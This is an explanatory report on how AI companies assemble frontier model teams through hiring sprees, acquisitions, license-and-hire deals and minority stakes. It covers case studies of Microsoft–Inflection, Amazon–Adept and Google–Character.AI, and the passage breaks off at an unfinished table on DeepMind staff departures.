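# How AI companies assemble frontier research teams through hiring sprees, acqui-hires and licensing deals

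## Four ways to assemble an AI research team quickly

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, recruit from a small pool of people who have trained such models. Since 2024, several companies whose own models trailed the best have tried to catch up by bringing in whole research teams at once, spending from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. They have done this in four ways: making offers to individual researchers; buying a startup; making a license-and-hire deal, in which the company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leaders and many of its staff without buying the startup; and taking a minority stake in a startup while hiring its founder.

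A frontier model is about as capable as the best model available at the time. A follower is a developer whose best model is clearly behind that standard, and a contender is one that keeps releasing frontier models as the standard rises. Time to frontier is the time from the start of a team-building effort to its first frontier model. Averaging it over only the successful efforts makes team-building look faster than it is, because the average leaves out efforts that never produce a frontier model.

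An AI company needs more than one good release to stay competitive, because its rivals keep training new models. *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, by the investment firm Heavybit, recounts that Meta began 2025 with a clear lead in open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, but had lost it to Qwen and other Chinese models by early 2026. *The AI Application Land Grab*, a commentary from July 2025, describes Llama 4, which Meta released that spring, as plainly short of the state of the art. This background helps explain Meta's recruiting in 2025.

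### What it takes to train a model

Training happens in stages, each starting from the model that the last one produced. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documented these stages in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models that it released with their data and code. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, which was 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest of the six. This stage uses most of the training compute (the amount of calculation involved), so to avoid repeating it, the team settled its main choices beforehand in small experiments. Mid-training continues with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

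Next, in post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of its largest model for each of five areas, such as search and tool use. Each copy attempted tasks in a simulated setting, a verifier scored the outcomes, and the training adjusted the copy to favor what succeeded. The team then merged the five copies into one and used worked demonstrations to fix the remaining gaps. Evaluation continues throughout because the results show what data the later stages need.

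Teams divide the work by stage of model development. The K2 Team's list of core contributors has 13 names under pretraining and its infrastructure, 20 under evaluation and 30 under post-training data, with many people in several groups. Some of the work is practical engineering. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) credits named people with tuning the connections between machines, fixing bugs and "emergency debugging", and lists the same four people under every training task.

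Eiso Kant, a co-founder of the startup Poolside, said model building is "90% engineering" in Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 podcast interview. Poolside then had fewer than 70 researchers and about 35 engineers, who ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month. Earlier, when the company had about five people, one fault in the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) delayed them by three weeks.

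These people also need data, code and chips. The K2 Team's release contains 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories, and a researcher who changes employers brings nothing like that with them. As for chips, outsiders hear about the final training run, but Kant called it anticlimactic and said most of the expense comes from the work leading up to it.

### The four routes

The simplest route is to offer a researcher more money. The hiring company pays only the researcher and gets no claim on the old employer's code or data. Work can start as soon as the notice period ends. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) notes that Meta also reportedly offered recruits a set quantity of chips for their own research. However, the company has to negotiate with each person separately, and the recruits may never have worked together.

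A company can bring in a whole team at once by buying a startup outright. When the buyer mainly wants the staff, the purchase is called an acqui-hire, but legally it is an ordinary acquisition. The buyer takes on the whole company, including its contracts and liabilities, and the shareholders divide the price in proportion to their shares. Venture capital investors usually hold a 1x liquidation preference, the right to recover their original investment before anyone else receives anything. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, emphasizes how evenly this treats shareholders. Heavybit describes the classic acqui-hire differently, saying that most of the money went to founders as retention packages and investors recovered at most their original investment. Both accounts can be right, because the buyer largely decides how much of its budget to label as purchase price and how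 much as pay.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, was an early large example of buying a research team outright. Most AI acquisitions are small. The investor Tunguz counts 5,700 from 2020 to 2025, of which only 21% disclosed a value, and even among the disclosed deals of 2025, three-quarters were worth $248 million or less. Large acquisitions can be slow, because they require notice to the US antitrust authorities and a waiting period. Hutchinson cites an estimate that significant merger investigations now average nearly a year.

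The license-and-hire deal avoids the wait. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) calls it a "reverse acquihire", Hutchinson calls it a "pracquisition", and Kevin Kwok coined the name "HALO", for "hire and license out", in Kwokchain's *The HALO Effect*. The founders and core staff resign from the startup and sign employment contracts with the buyer. At the same time, the buyer pays the startup for a license, which the tax firm Andersen (2025) describes as non-exclusive and fully prepaid, and the startup passes most of the fee on to its shareholders. In the standard form, the buyer gets new employees and permission to use the technology, but no shares in the company. The parties have treated such deals as exempt from merger review, which is one reason they use this form, and staff can start work within days of closing.

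Hutchinson argues that companies that mainly want the people still pay for a license to avoid lawsuits. Investors could accuse directors who let the staff leave for nothing of breaching their duties, whereas a fee lets the board present the deal as a commercial sale of technology. This motive was unusually clear in Microsoft's 2024 deal with the startup Inflection, which included $620 million for the license and another $30 million for a waiver of claims over the hiring. The share of staff who move varies widely. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly seventy employees did, but when Amazon paid the robotics startup Covariant $380 million later that year, it took the founders and about a quarter of the employees, by Fridman's account.

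A minority investment leaves more of the startup intact. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with some of its technical staff. The money in such a deal goes to existing shareholders if the buyer purchases their shares, or to the startup if it issues new ones. Either way, the buyer holds a stake without control and loses money if the startup declines, which is why Hutchinson considers this arrangement friendlier to the remaining investors. The new hires can start without waiting for a takeover to close.

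### A license-and-hire deal in round numbers

Suppose a startup with 100 staff has raised $400 million. Early investors paid $100 million for 25% of the shares, and later investors paid $300 million for 15%. The founders hold 30% and the staff hold the other 30%, but a third of the staff's shares have not vested because their holders have not yet stayed long enough to earn them. A large company hires the founders and 60 of the staff, promises them $450 million in pay over four years, and pays the startup $1 billion for a non-exclusive license and a waiver of claims. The startup keeps $100 million to continue operating and distributes $900 million. Vested shares make up 90% of the total, so each percentage point receives $10 million before tax.

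| Holder | Paid in | Receives, in proportion to shares | Receives, if the 1x preference applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors (25%) | $100m | $250m | $200m |
| Later investors (15%) | $300m | $150m | $300m |
| Founders (30%) | – | $300m | $240m |
| Staff, vested shares (20%) | – | $200m | $160m |
| Staff, unvested shares (10%) | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the later investors take back their $300 million first, and the remaining $600 million goes to the other 75 points at $8 million each. The early investors have a preference too, but they get more by giving it up and sharing the $600 million. A preference applies only if the startup's investment contracts count such a deal as a sale. Hutchinson thinks contracts that do so may become standard.

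The table leaves out the $450 million in pay. If the buyer had put that money into the fee instead, each point would have brought $15 million rather than $10 million, which is roughly what investors complain about. Kwok argues in Kwokchain that the deals so far have aimed to pay investors and remaining staff as an acquisition would. Hutchinson holds that they generally get far less. They differ partly because Kwok is describing what the deals aim to do, while Hutchinson is describing what investors and staff are entitled to. Kwok wants fair payment written into standard contracts, calls the treatment of unvested shares a grey area, and notes that the payouts are taxed as income, not capital gains. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* reports that when Google licensed the technology of the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, recent employees at first got nothing.

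The invented startup still has 40 staff, $100 million, its old models and code, and the right to license them again. Its shareholders may well keep their shares, as Inflection's investors did, according to EquityZen, a marketplace for private-company shares. The company needs new leaders and quite possibly a new line of business, because the people who would most likely have built its next model have left.

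### What holds a follower back

Which of these routes is worth the money depends on what the follower lacks. The most obvious possibility is experienced researchers. Fridman argues that relatively few people have worked on the most advanced systems, and that the companies that want them are all after the same ones. If a follower lacks only these researchers, it should get most of the benefit from hiring the right individuals, whether or not their colleagues come too. Kant's experience is some evidence against this explanation. Poolside at first deliberately hired no researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and one of its engineers became a productive reinforcement-learning researcher in about six months. But by Kant's own account, Poolside was not at the frontier.

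Alternatively, the know-how may stay with organizations. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. Some is organizational knowledge, which resides in a company's code, data, tools and routines rather than in any one person. Kant compares a model developer to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. He says someone who had been there from the early days could rebuild it, having seen every decision, but a visitor who walked in today could not. The comparison also implies that a few long-serving people could take the know-how with them. Poolside took three years to reach a model its founders were happy with, and then needed only five to eight weeks from the start of training to the release of each new one. This suggests that the organization had learned, although more reliable hardware and the published research of Chinese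 laboratories must account for part of the improvement.

The limit may instead be compute. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a license to its model-building software and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) quotes Poolside's letter to its investors. The company had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. It said that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough for a model to rival the frontier, and that the next year's frontier would require a cluster far more than ten times larger. But Poolside was explaining to its investors why it had stopped, so it had a reason to blame a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of ideas.

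The three explanations lead to different expectations about any given deal.

| | Researchers are scarce | Know-how stays with organizations | Compute is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Highest for a few individuals; the license fee only keeps investors quiet | A premium for intact teams and their tools, above the sum of individual offers | Chips take most of the budget; teams without chips sell cheaply |
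| Speed | A frontier model about one training cycle after the hires arrive | Slow for a group of strangers, faster for a team that moves together with its tools | Depends on when the cluster starts up, whatever the hiring date |
| Retention | Losing a few stars is an immediate setback | Losing one person does little harm; breaking up the group does a lot | Departures matter little while the chips remain; people leave for larger clusters |
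| Results | Success follows the stars, and their old employers slip | A weak first model, then better ones from the same group | Developers rank roughly by training compute |

Price is the weakest of these tests. Kwokchain points out that almost any payment looks small to a company that thinks trillions of dollars are at stake. Such a company may overpay whichever explanation is true. How quickly a follower reaches the frontier is a better test, especially if it already has plenty of chips. If it hires well-known researchers from several rivals and still takes years, its main problem can't have been a lack of researchers or compute. Quick success would be harder to interpret, because chips attract researchers, and a company with plenty of one tends to get plenty of the other. A follower may also be short of researchers at first and then, once it has hired them, short of chips for them to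 use.

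## Microsoft–Inflection and Amazon–Adept, the first license-and-hire deals

Microsoft and Amazon made the first large license-and-hire deals in AI in March and June 2024. Both had plenty of money and chips, and both run cloud businesses that rent computing power to much of the industry. Each was already partnered with a leading developer, Microsoft with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but neither had a frontier model of its own. If experienced researchers were all they lacked, the deals should have enabled each company to build one within a year or so.

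### Inflection's team moves to Microsoft

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot for friendly conversation. Its co-founders included Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, who led the research. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, and Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* puts its total funding at $1.5 billion in less than two years. In early March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, a model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 in Inflection's own tests with 40% of the training compute. But Pi had to compete with ChatGPT and chatbots from Google and Microsoft, all made by companies that could spend far more.

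On March 19, 2024, Microsoft, which had invested in Inflection, announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their seventy or so colleagues. Two days later, a person familiar with the deal said Microsoft was paying a total of $650 million for the license and the legal waiver, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). That was a little over $9 million per employee, compared with the more than $20 million per employee that investors had put in.

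Inflection used the fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. A return of 1.5 times on the 2023 investment alone would have cost nearly $2 billion, three times the fee, so the remaining investors must have received less.

Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products. A Microsoft spokesperson said the $650 million payment was needed to fully compensate Inflection's investors and to prevent lawsuits accusing the new employees of taking trade secrets. By that account, most of the money was not for the models, so the license fee is a poor guide to their value. Britain's competition regulator later ruled that the hiring amounted to a merger but allowed the deal to stand.

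Inflection shifted its focus from consumers to helping other companies train and adapt models, a business The Decoder describes as an "AI studio". The Decoder also judged that Inflection had stopped competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems right because the company had just lost most of its researchers.

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division responsible for consumer products including the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine. The Inflection team therefore had to maintain existing products as well as build models.

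### Seventeen months to thirteenth place

Microsoft AI began public testing of its first foundation model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, seventeen months after the hiring. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* reports that it was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

*Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that MAI-1-preview entered in thirteenth place on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models above it included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the best from OpenAI and Google. CIO Insider adds that DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, which were already about half a year old, also ranked above it. A popularity vote is a rough measure, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that MAI-1-preview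 was well short of the frontier. Relative to the leading models, the team was further behind than Inflection had been just before the deal.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is part of the explanation. The two companies had divided the work for years. eWeek's *Microsoft’s Two New AI Models Rival OpenAI's Similar Options* describes Microsoft as supplying much of the cloud infrastructure while OpenAI concentrated on creating the models. Microsoft could then put those models into Copilot and offer them to its cloud customers. Training its own frontier model would have cost a great deal and duplicated what it already had.

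Suleyman said in November 2025 that the contract had also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work) on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners and keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. A limit on training compute remained only for AGI work that used OpenAI's technology.

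The dates support Suleyman's account, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the contract for a disappointing model. Microsoft formed its Superintelligence Team under Suleyman on November 6, 2025, nine days after the announcement, to build frontier models, according to a Japanese slide deck on Speaker Deck. The old cap ruled out the largest training runs, but without knowing its size, one can't tell whether it limited MAI-1-preview, which may have been weak for other reasons.

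### Microsoft after the new contract

The results improved in 2026. In June Microsoft presented seven models, led by MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Microsoft compared it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model. According to the slide deck on Speaker Deck, Microsoft AI does not use distillation, the common shortcut of training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. That choice probably slowed its progress. Microsoft AI was also still using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alongside its own models, according to the deck.

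In October Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a better base model (the output of pretraining alone) than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with a quarter of the compute. The stock market barely reacted, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models, and measured how well each model understands and predicts patterns in information.

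Pretraining teaches a model to make this kind of prediction, so the result is good evidence that Microsoft had learned to pretrain well. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which also depend heavily on post-training. OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6 models by the following month, when Microsoft released seven more models.

Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents this second batch mainly as good value. MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. On one cybersecurity benchmark, MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task. By these figures, Microsoft was close to the frontier in coding 32 months after it hired Inflection's team, but it had not been there long enough to count as a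 contender.

By then, much of the credit belonged to other people. Ali Farhadi, formerly head of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was leading the Superintelligence Team by August 2026. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he described self-sufficiency in AI as the long-term mission, and Microsoft had also hired other researchers from Ai2. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November, when he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). The Inflection deal had supplied lasting leadership, but it is much harder to say how far the 2026 models depended on the others who came with Suleyman.

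### Adept's founders move to Amazon

Adept wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in ordinary software the way an office worker does. David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, founded it in 2022 with two researchers from Google, who soon left to start another company. Investors valued Adept at $1 billion in 2023, but it never had a successful commercial product, according to The Star's *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). By the spring of 2024 it was reportedly in talks with several large companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Adept said that if it had continued to build both general intelligence and a business product, raising money would have taken much of its attention.

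Amazon announced its deal in late June. Luan, four other co-founders and much of the research staff joined Amazon, which took a non-exclusive license to Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets. GeekWire published the memo in which Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's AGI organization, introduced them. Luan was to lead a group called AGI Autonomy and take over an existing Amazon team that worked on automating office tasks. A few product designers went to the devices division instead. Prasad did not put Luan in charge of training Amazon's main language models.

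Amazon may have hired about 40 of Adept's roughly 60 employees. *Amazon Onboards Adept* says Amazon hired two-thirds of the staff, and Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 people would stay at Adept. If those 20 were the remaining third, Amazon hired about 40, which fits GeekWire's later description of "several dozen". LinkedIn showed about 100 employees at Adept, which would mean that four-fifths left, but LinkedIn counts often include people who have already gone.

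Amazon never disclosed the fee. The best account of the money, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024), reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in. These add up to about $440 million, though the fee may have been smaller if Adept also returned some of its unspent cash. Adept's investors made no profit, unlike the favored investors in Inflection. Luan oversaw the arrangement because the founders did not want their backers to lose money.

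Albergotti argues that Amazon wanted only the people, and could have hired the best of them with large bonuses. In his view, Amazon paid to protect the founders' reputations, since anyone who abandons investors will struggle to raise money again. Amazon's statement that it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology supports him. But Prasad wrote in his memo that the license "will accelerate our roadmap" for agents. He may have meant it, since a license lets new employees keep using code and data they already know, which saves time even if nobody would have bought the technology by itself.

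The remaining employees kept Adept going under its head of engineering, Zach Brock, and concentrated on agents for businesses.

### Luan's laboratory and the end of Nova

In December 2024 Amazon set up the AGI Lab in San Francisco around the people from Adept. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had come to Amazon that August through the Covariant deal, also joined the lab. Covariant made software for warehouse robots, and nobody at the time presented the deal as a way to get a language model. Amazon wanted the software for its fleet of more than 750,000 robots, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*.

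The lab's main product was Nova Act, a model and service that operates a web browser for a user. Amazon released a preview in March 2025, nine months after the Adept deal, and customers were still using the service in 2026. Nova Act is very close to what Adept had set out to build, so it is the one result clearly traceable to Adept's people.

Amazon's general-purpose models came from elsewhere in Prasad's organization. The company introduced the Nova family in December 2024. In a memo that Amazon published in December 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, credited Prasad with twelve models in two years and tens of thousands of corporate customers, and announced that Prasad was leaving. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the cloud business, in charge of models, chips and quantum computing, and made Abbeel head of frontier model research. Jassy praised the Nova models' value for money.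 Fortune (2025) cited two years of reports that Amazon's AI work had fallen behind, and said former employees blamed the Alexa voice assistant's troubles partly on a lack of adequate data.

In June 2026, DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work and said he hoped to be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Luan had already left in February, according to GeekWire. By the end of July, Amazon had closed the San Francisco site and cut jobs in the AGI organization. GeekWire reported that the lab had employed about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of those from Adept had left. If about 40 people came over in 2024, at most about two-thirds of them were still at Amazon two years later, even before counting the layoffs.

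Amazon then stopped developing most of its Nova models, including the largest text model and the image and video generators. It continued to support existing customers, but staff described the models as being in "keep the lights on" mode, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon moved the resources to a single new model under Abbeel.

### How good Ergo is

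Amazon released that model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. Unlike Nova, it is open-weight. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active at a time, and is the first product of a team Amazon had assembled eleven months earlier, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026).

Amazon (2026) published an unusually full comparison with other companies' models. The table below shows a selection; higher scores are better. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, and the three models on the right are closed.

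| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
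| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

DeepSWE no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. Ergo scores like a frontier model on it, but the older GPT-5.5 does nearly as well. On the harder tests, Ergo is far behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, especially on long tasks, though it beats GPT-5.5 on every test. Amazon had therefore overtaken OpenAI's previous generation and was competing for first place among open-weight models 29 months after hiring Adept's team.

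Adept appears to have contributed little to Ergo. The head of the team that built the model came from Covariant, and Luan had left ten months before the release. Some of the remaining Adept staff may well have worked on it, and a model meant for long tasks in software could have drawn on what the AGI Lab had learned about agents. But Amazon had kept the people from Adept largely apart from the training of its base models, and then closed their laboratory.

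### Partners, chips and know-how

Both buyers had reasons not to hurry. Microsoft can't rent a chip to OpenAI or another customer while using it to train its own model. Amazon has invested $33 billion in Anthropic, and its Bedrock service makes money whichever developer's model a customer picks. Some of the delay may therefore have been deliberate. That explanation is more convincing for Microsoft, because a contract restricted its work on frontier models until late 2025. No known contract stopped Amazon from training them. It built a dozen models in two years, and the executive in charge conceded that they had fallen short.

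A shortage of chips does not convincingly explain MAI-1-preview's ranking either. DeepSeek reported training the base model under R1 on about 2,000 chips, and R1 still ranked above MAI-1-preview, which used 15,000. If Suleyman's figures are right, Microsoft later matched an OpenAI base model with a quarter of the compute. Microsoft lacked more than a larger cluster in 2025. But a research team does not necessarily get all of its company's chips, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon has published how much computing its model builders had from month to month.

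The evidence on know-how is better, because nearly all of Inflection's team moved together and Microsoft licensed the models they had built. The team was still not quick, as it should have been if organizational knowledge were the main limit and traveled with an intact team. One possible reason is that part of the knowledge lay in arrangements that did not move, such as the routines for running a particular cluster. Another is that some of it became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and a team that had learned to build earlier kinds of models had to learn this too. Microsoft's weak first model and stronger later ones fit an organization that was slowly learning, but the improvement could also reflect the many new people it had hired by 2026.

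Adept is a poorer test of whether researchers were the scarce resource. Its staff specialized in agents, Amazon assigned them to that work, and they built an agent in nine months. Hiring them could not have fixed Nova's base models unless they had worked on those models. Their departures are better evidence, because Amazon lost Luan and many of the others and still released its best model within the year. Those individuals therefore can't have been indispensable to it.

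Both companies did better after they gave one team the job of building a frontier model. Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 eleven months after forming its Superintelligence Team, and Amazon's new team took about as long to produce Ergo. Each team inherited well over a year of its company's work on data, training code and clusters, so a newcomer would need longer than eleven months. Counting from the original deals gives 29 months or more, but that includes a long period when neither company had given the job to one team.

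## Google and Character.AI, a founder bought back and lost again

Google made a similar deal in August 2024. It paid the chatbot startup Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion and rehired the startup's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, who had left Google three years earlier. Microsoft and Amazon had needed people to build models they lacked, but Google already had a large research staff, its own AI chips and the Gemini family of models, and mainly wanted Shazeer. He left again in the summer of 2026, less than two years after returning, and several other senior people left that summer too. Google's case is therefore also an example of a leading developer losing the kind of researcher that companies trying to catch up pay so much to hire.

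### Why Shazeer left in 2021

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and first worked on spelling correction for its search engine, according to Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*. In 2017 he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas later helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot based on a large language model.

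Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product, and Shazeer left in frustration in October 2021. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that described Google as too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to succeed in AI. He and De Freitas founded Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months after he left Google.

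In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) attribute Google's caution to a fear of disrupting its core business. If they are right, Google's managers chose not to release a chatbot even though the company had the researchers, know-how and chips to do so before anyone else, and hiring more researchers would not have kept it from falling behind.

### The deal of August 2024

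Google took a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Most of the staff stayed, according to Siegler's *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same*, and the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive.

The startup's leaders told employees that investors would receive about $88 a share, 2.5 times the price in a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. At that price the whole company was worth around $2.5 billion, so Google paid roughly what it would have cost to buy it outright. Inflection's favored investors had received 1.5 times their money, and Adept's investors had only gotten their money back.

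The employees who stayed also did well. Their unvested options kept vesting until the end of July 2026, each with a guaranteed payout of $88 from a fund that Character.AI set aside out of the license fee. This gave them a reason to stay for two years. After that they could still earn options, but without a guaranteed value.

Character.AI stopped building its own models and switched to other companies' models. Its leaders presented this as a change of strategy, but Siegler considers such explanations cover for the founders' departure. Much like Inflection, the startup kept making chatbots but no longer developed frontier models.

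Siegler also doubted that Google would make much use of the technology it had licensed. Google had its own models, so it probably paid most of the fee to get Shazeer back without a fight with his investors. According to Kahn, Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars, so well over half of the $2.7 billion must have gone to other people. Google paid more than $120 million for each month that Shazeer stayed, though it also got some of his colleagues.

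### Shazeer's share in Gemini

Shazeer became a vice president of engineering and a co-lead of Gemini. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* reports that he is widely credited as one of the main architects of the Gemini models.

Google did well while he was there. Kan and colleagues call Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, arguably the best model in the world at the time, and say it led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. But *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the model ranked third of 161 on Epoch's own index at its release.

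Google had arguably the best model in the world fifteen months after it rehired Shazeer. Microsoft's roughly seventy recruits from Inflection needed seventeen months to reach thirteenth place. Most of that difference must come from the organizations the new hires joined. Google had owned DeepMind for a decade and had been releasing Gemini models since December 2023, eight months before the Character.AI deal.

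Shazeer also shared the leadership with three others. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had co-founded the Google Brain research group and started the program that makes TPUs, Google's AI chips. Oriol Vinyals was a vice president at DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu was its chief technology officer.

Shazeer's best-known ideas can't account for the improvement either. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts transformer, and he had a large part in developing both designs before he left in 2021. Google and its competitors kept using them while he was away. When he returned in 2024, he could newly contribute his judgment about which ideas to try next and three years' experience of building models at a startup. That may have helped Google a lot, but because four people were in charge, the models' results can't show how much of the credit is his.

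### The departures of June and August 2026

On June 18, 2026, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that he would work there on methods of building models. Within two days, John Jumper said he was going to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 5% the following Monday.

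Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him to Anthropic a few days later. They were less famous but may have been a more direct loss to Gemini. According to Enterprise DNA, Adler worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pretraining.

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper publicly gave a reason for leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public soon, which could make early shareholders extremely rich. Google had tried to keep its best researchers with special stock options that vest unusually fast, which pay people sooner but also mean they forfeit less if they quit. Kahn doubts that money was the main motive, especially for Jumper, and reports that current and former employees were making the same complaints about bureaucracy and caution that appeared in the 2021 memo.

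On August 5, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time for the big picture. He may have wanted it for a while, since Tech Brew cites a report that he had begun to step back at least a year earlier. *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at DeepMind saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that Google denied this.

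Dean left on the same day, after 27 years. In a message to employees, published in his and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that Dean and another senior engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat, were starting an independent public benefit corporation. Google would be a founding investor and would supply cloud computing. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) mistakenly counts Dean among the researchers who went to Anthropic.

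Dean's co-founders at the new company, Discovery Loop, are Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google lost Dean's daily work but kept a share in his new company. It got no such share when Shazeer joined OpenAI. With Vinyals and Dean gone as well, Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead left.

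### Where the leavers went

Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in August. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

DeepMind was still growing, but more slowly. It hired about two people for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. The table compares DeepMind with its main competitors.

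| Company | Hires for each departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
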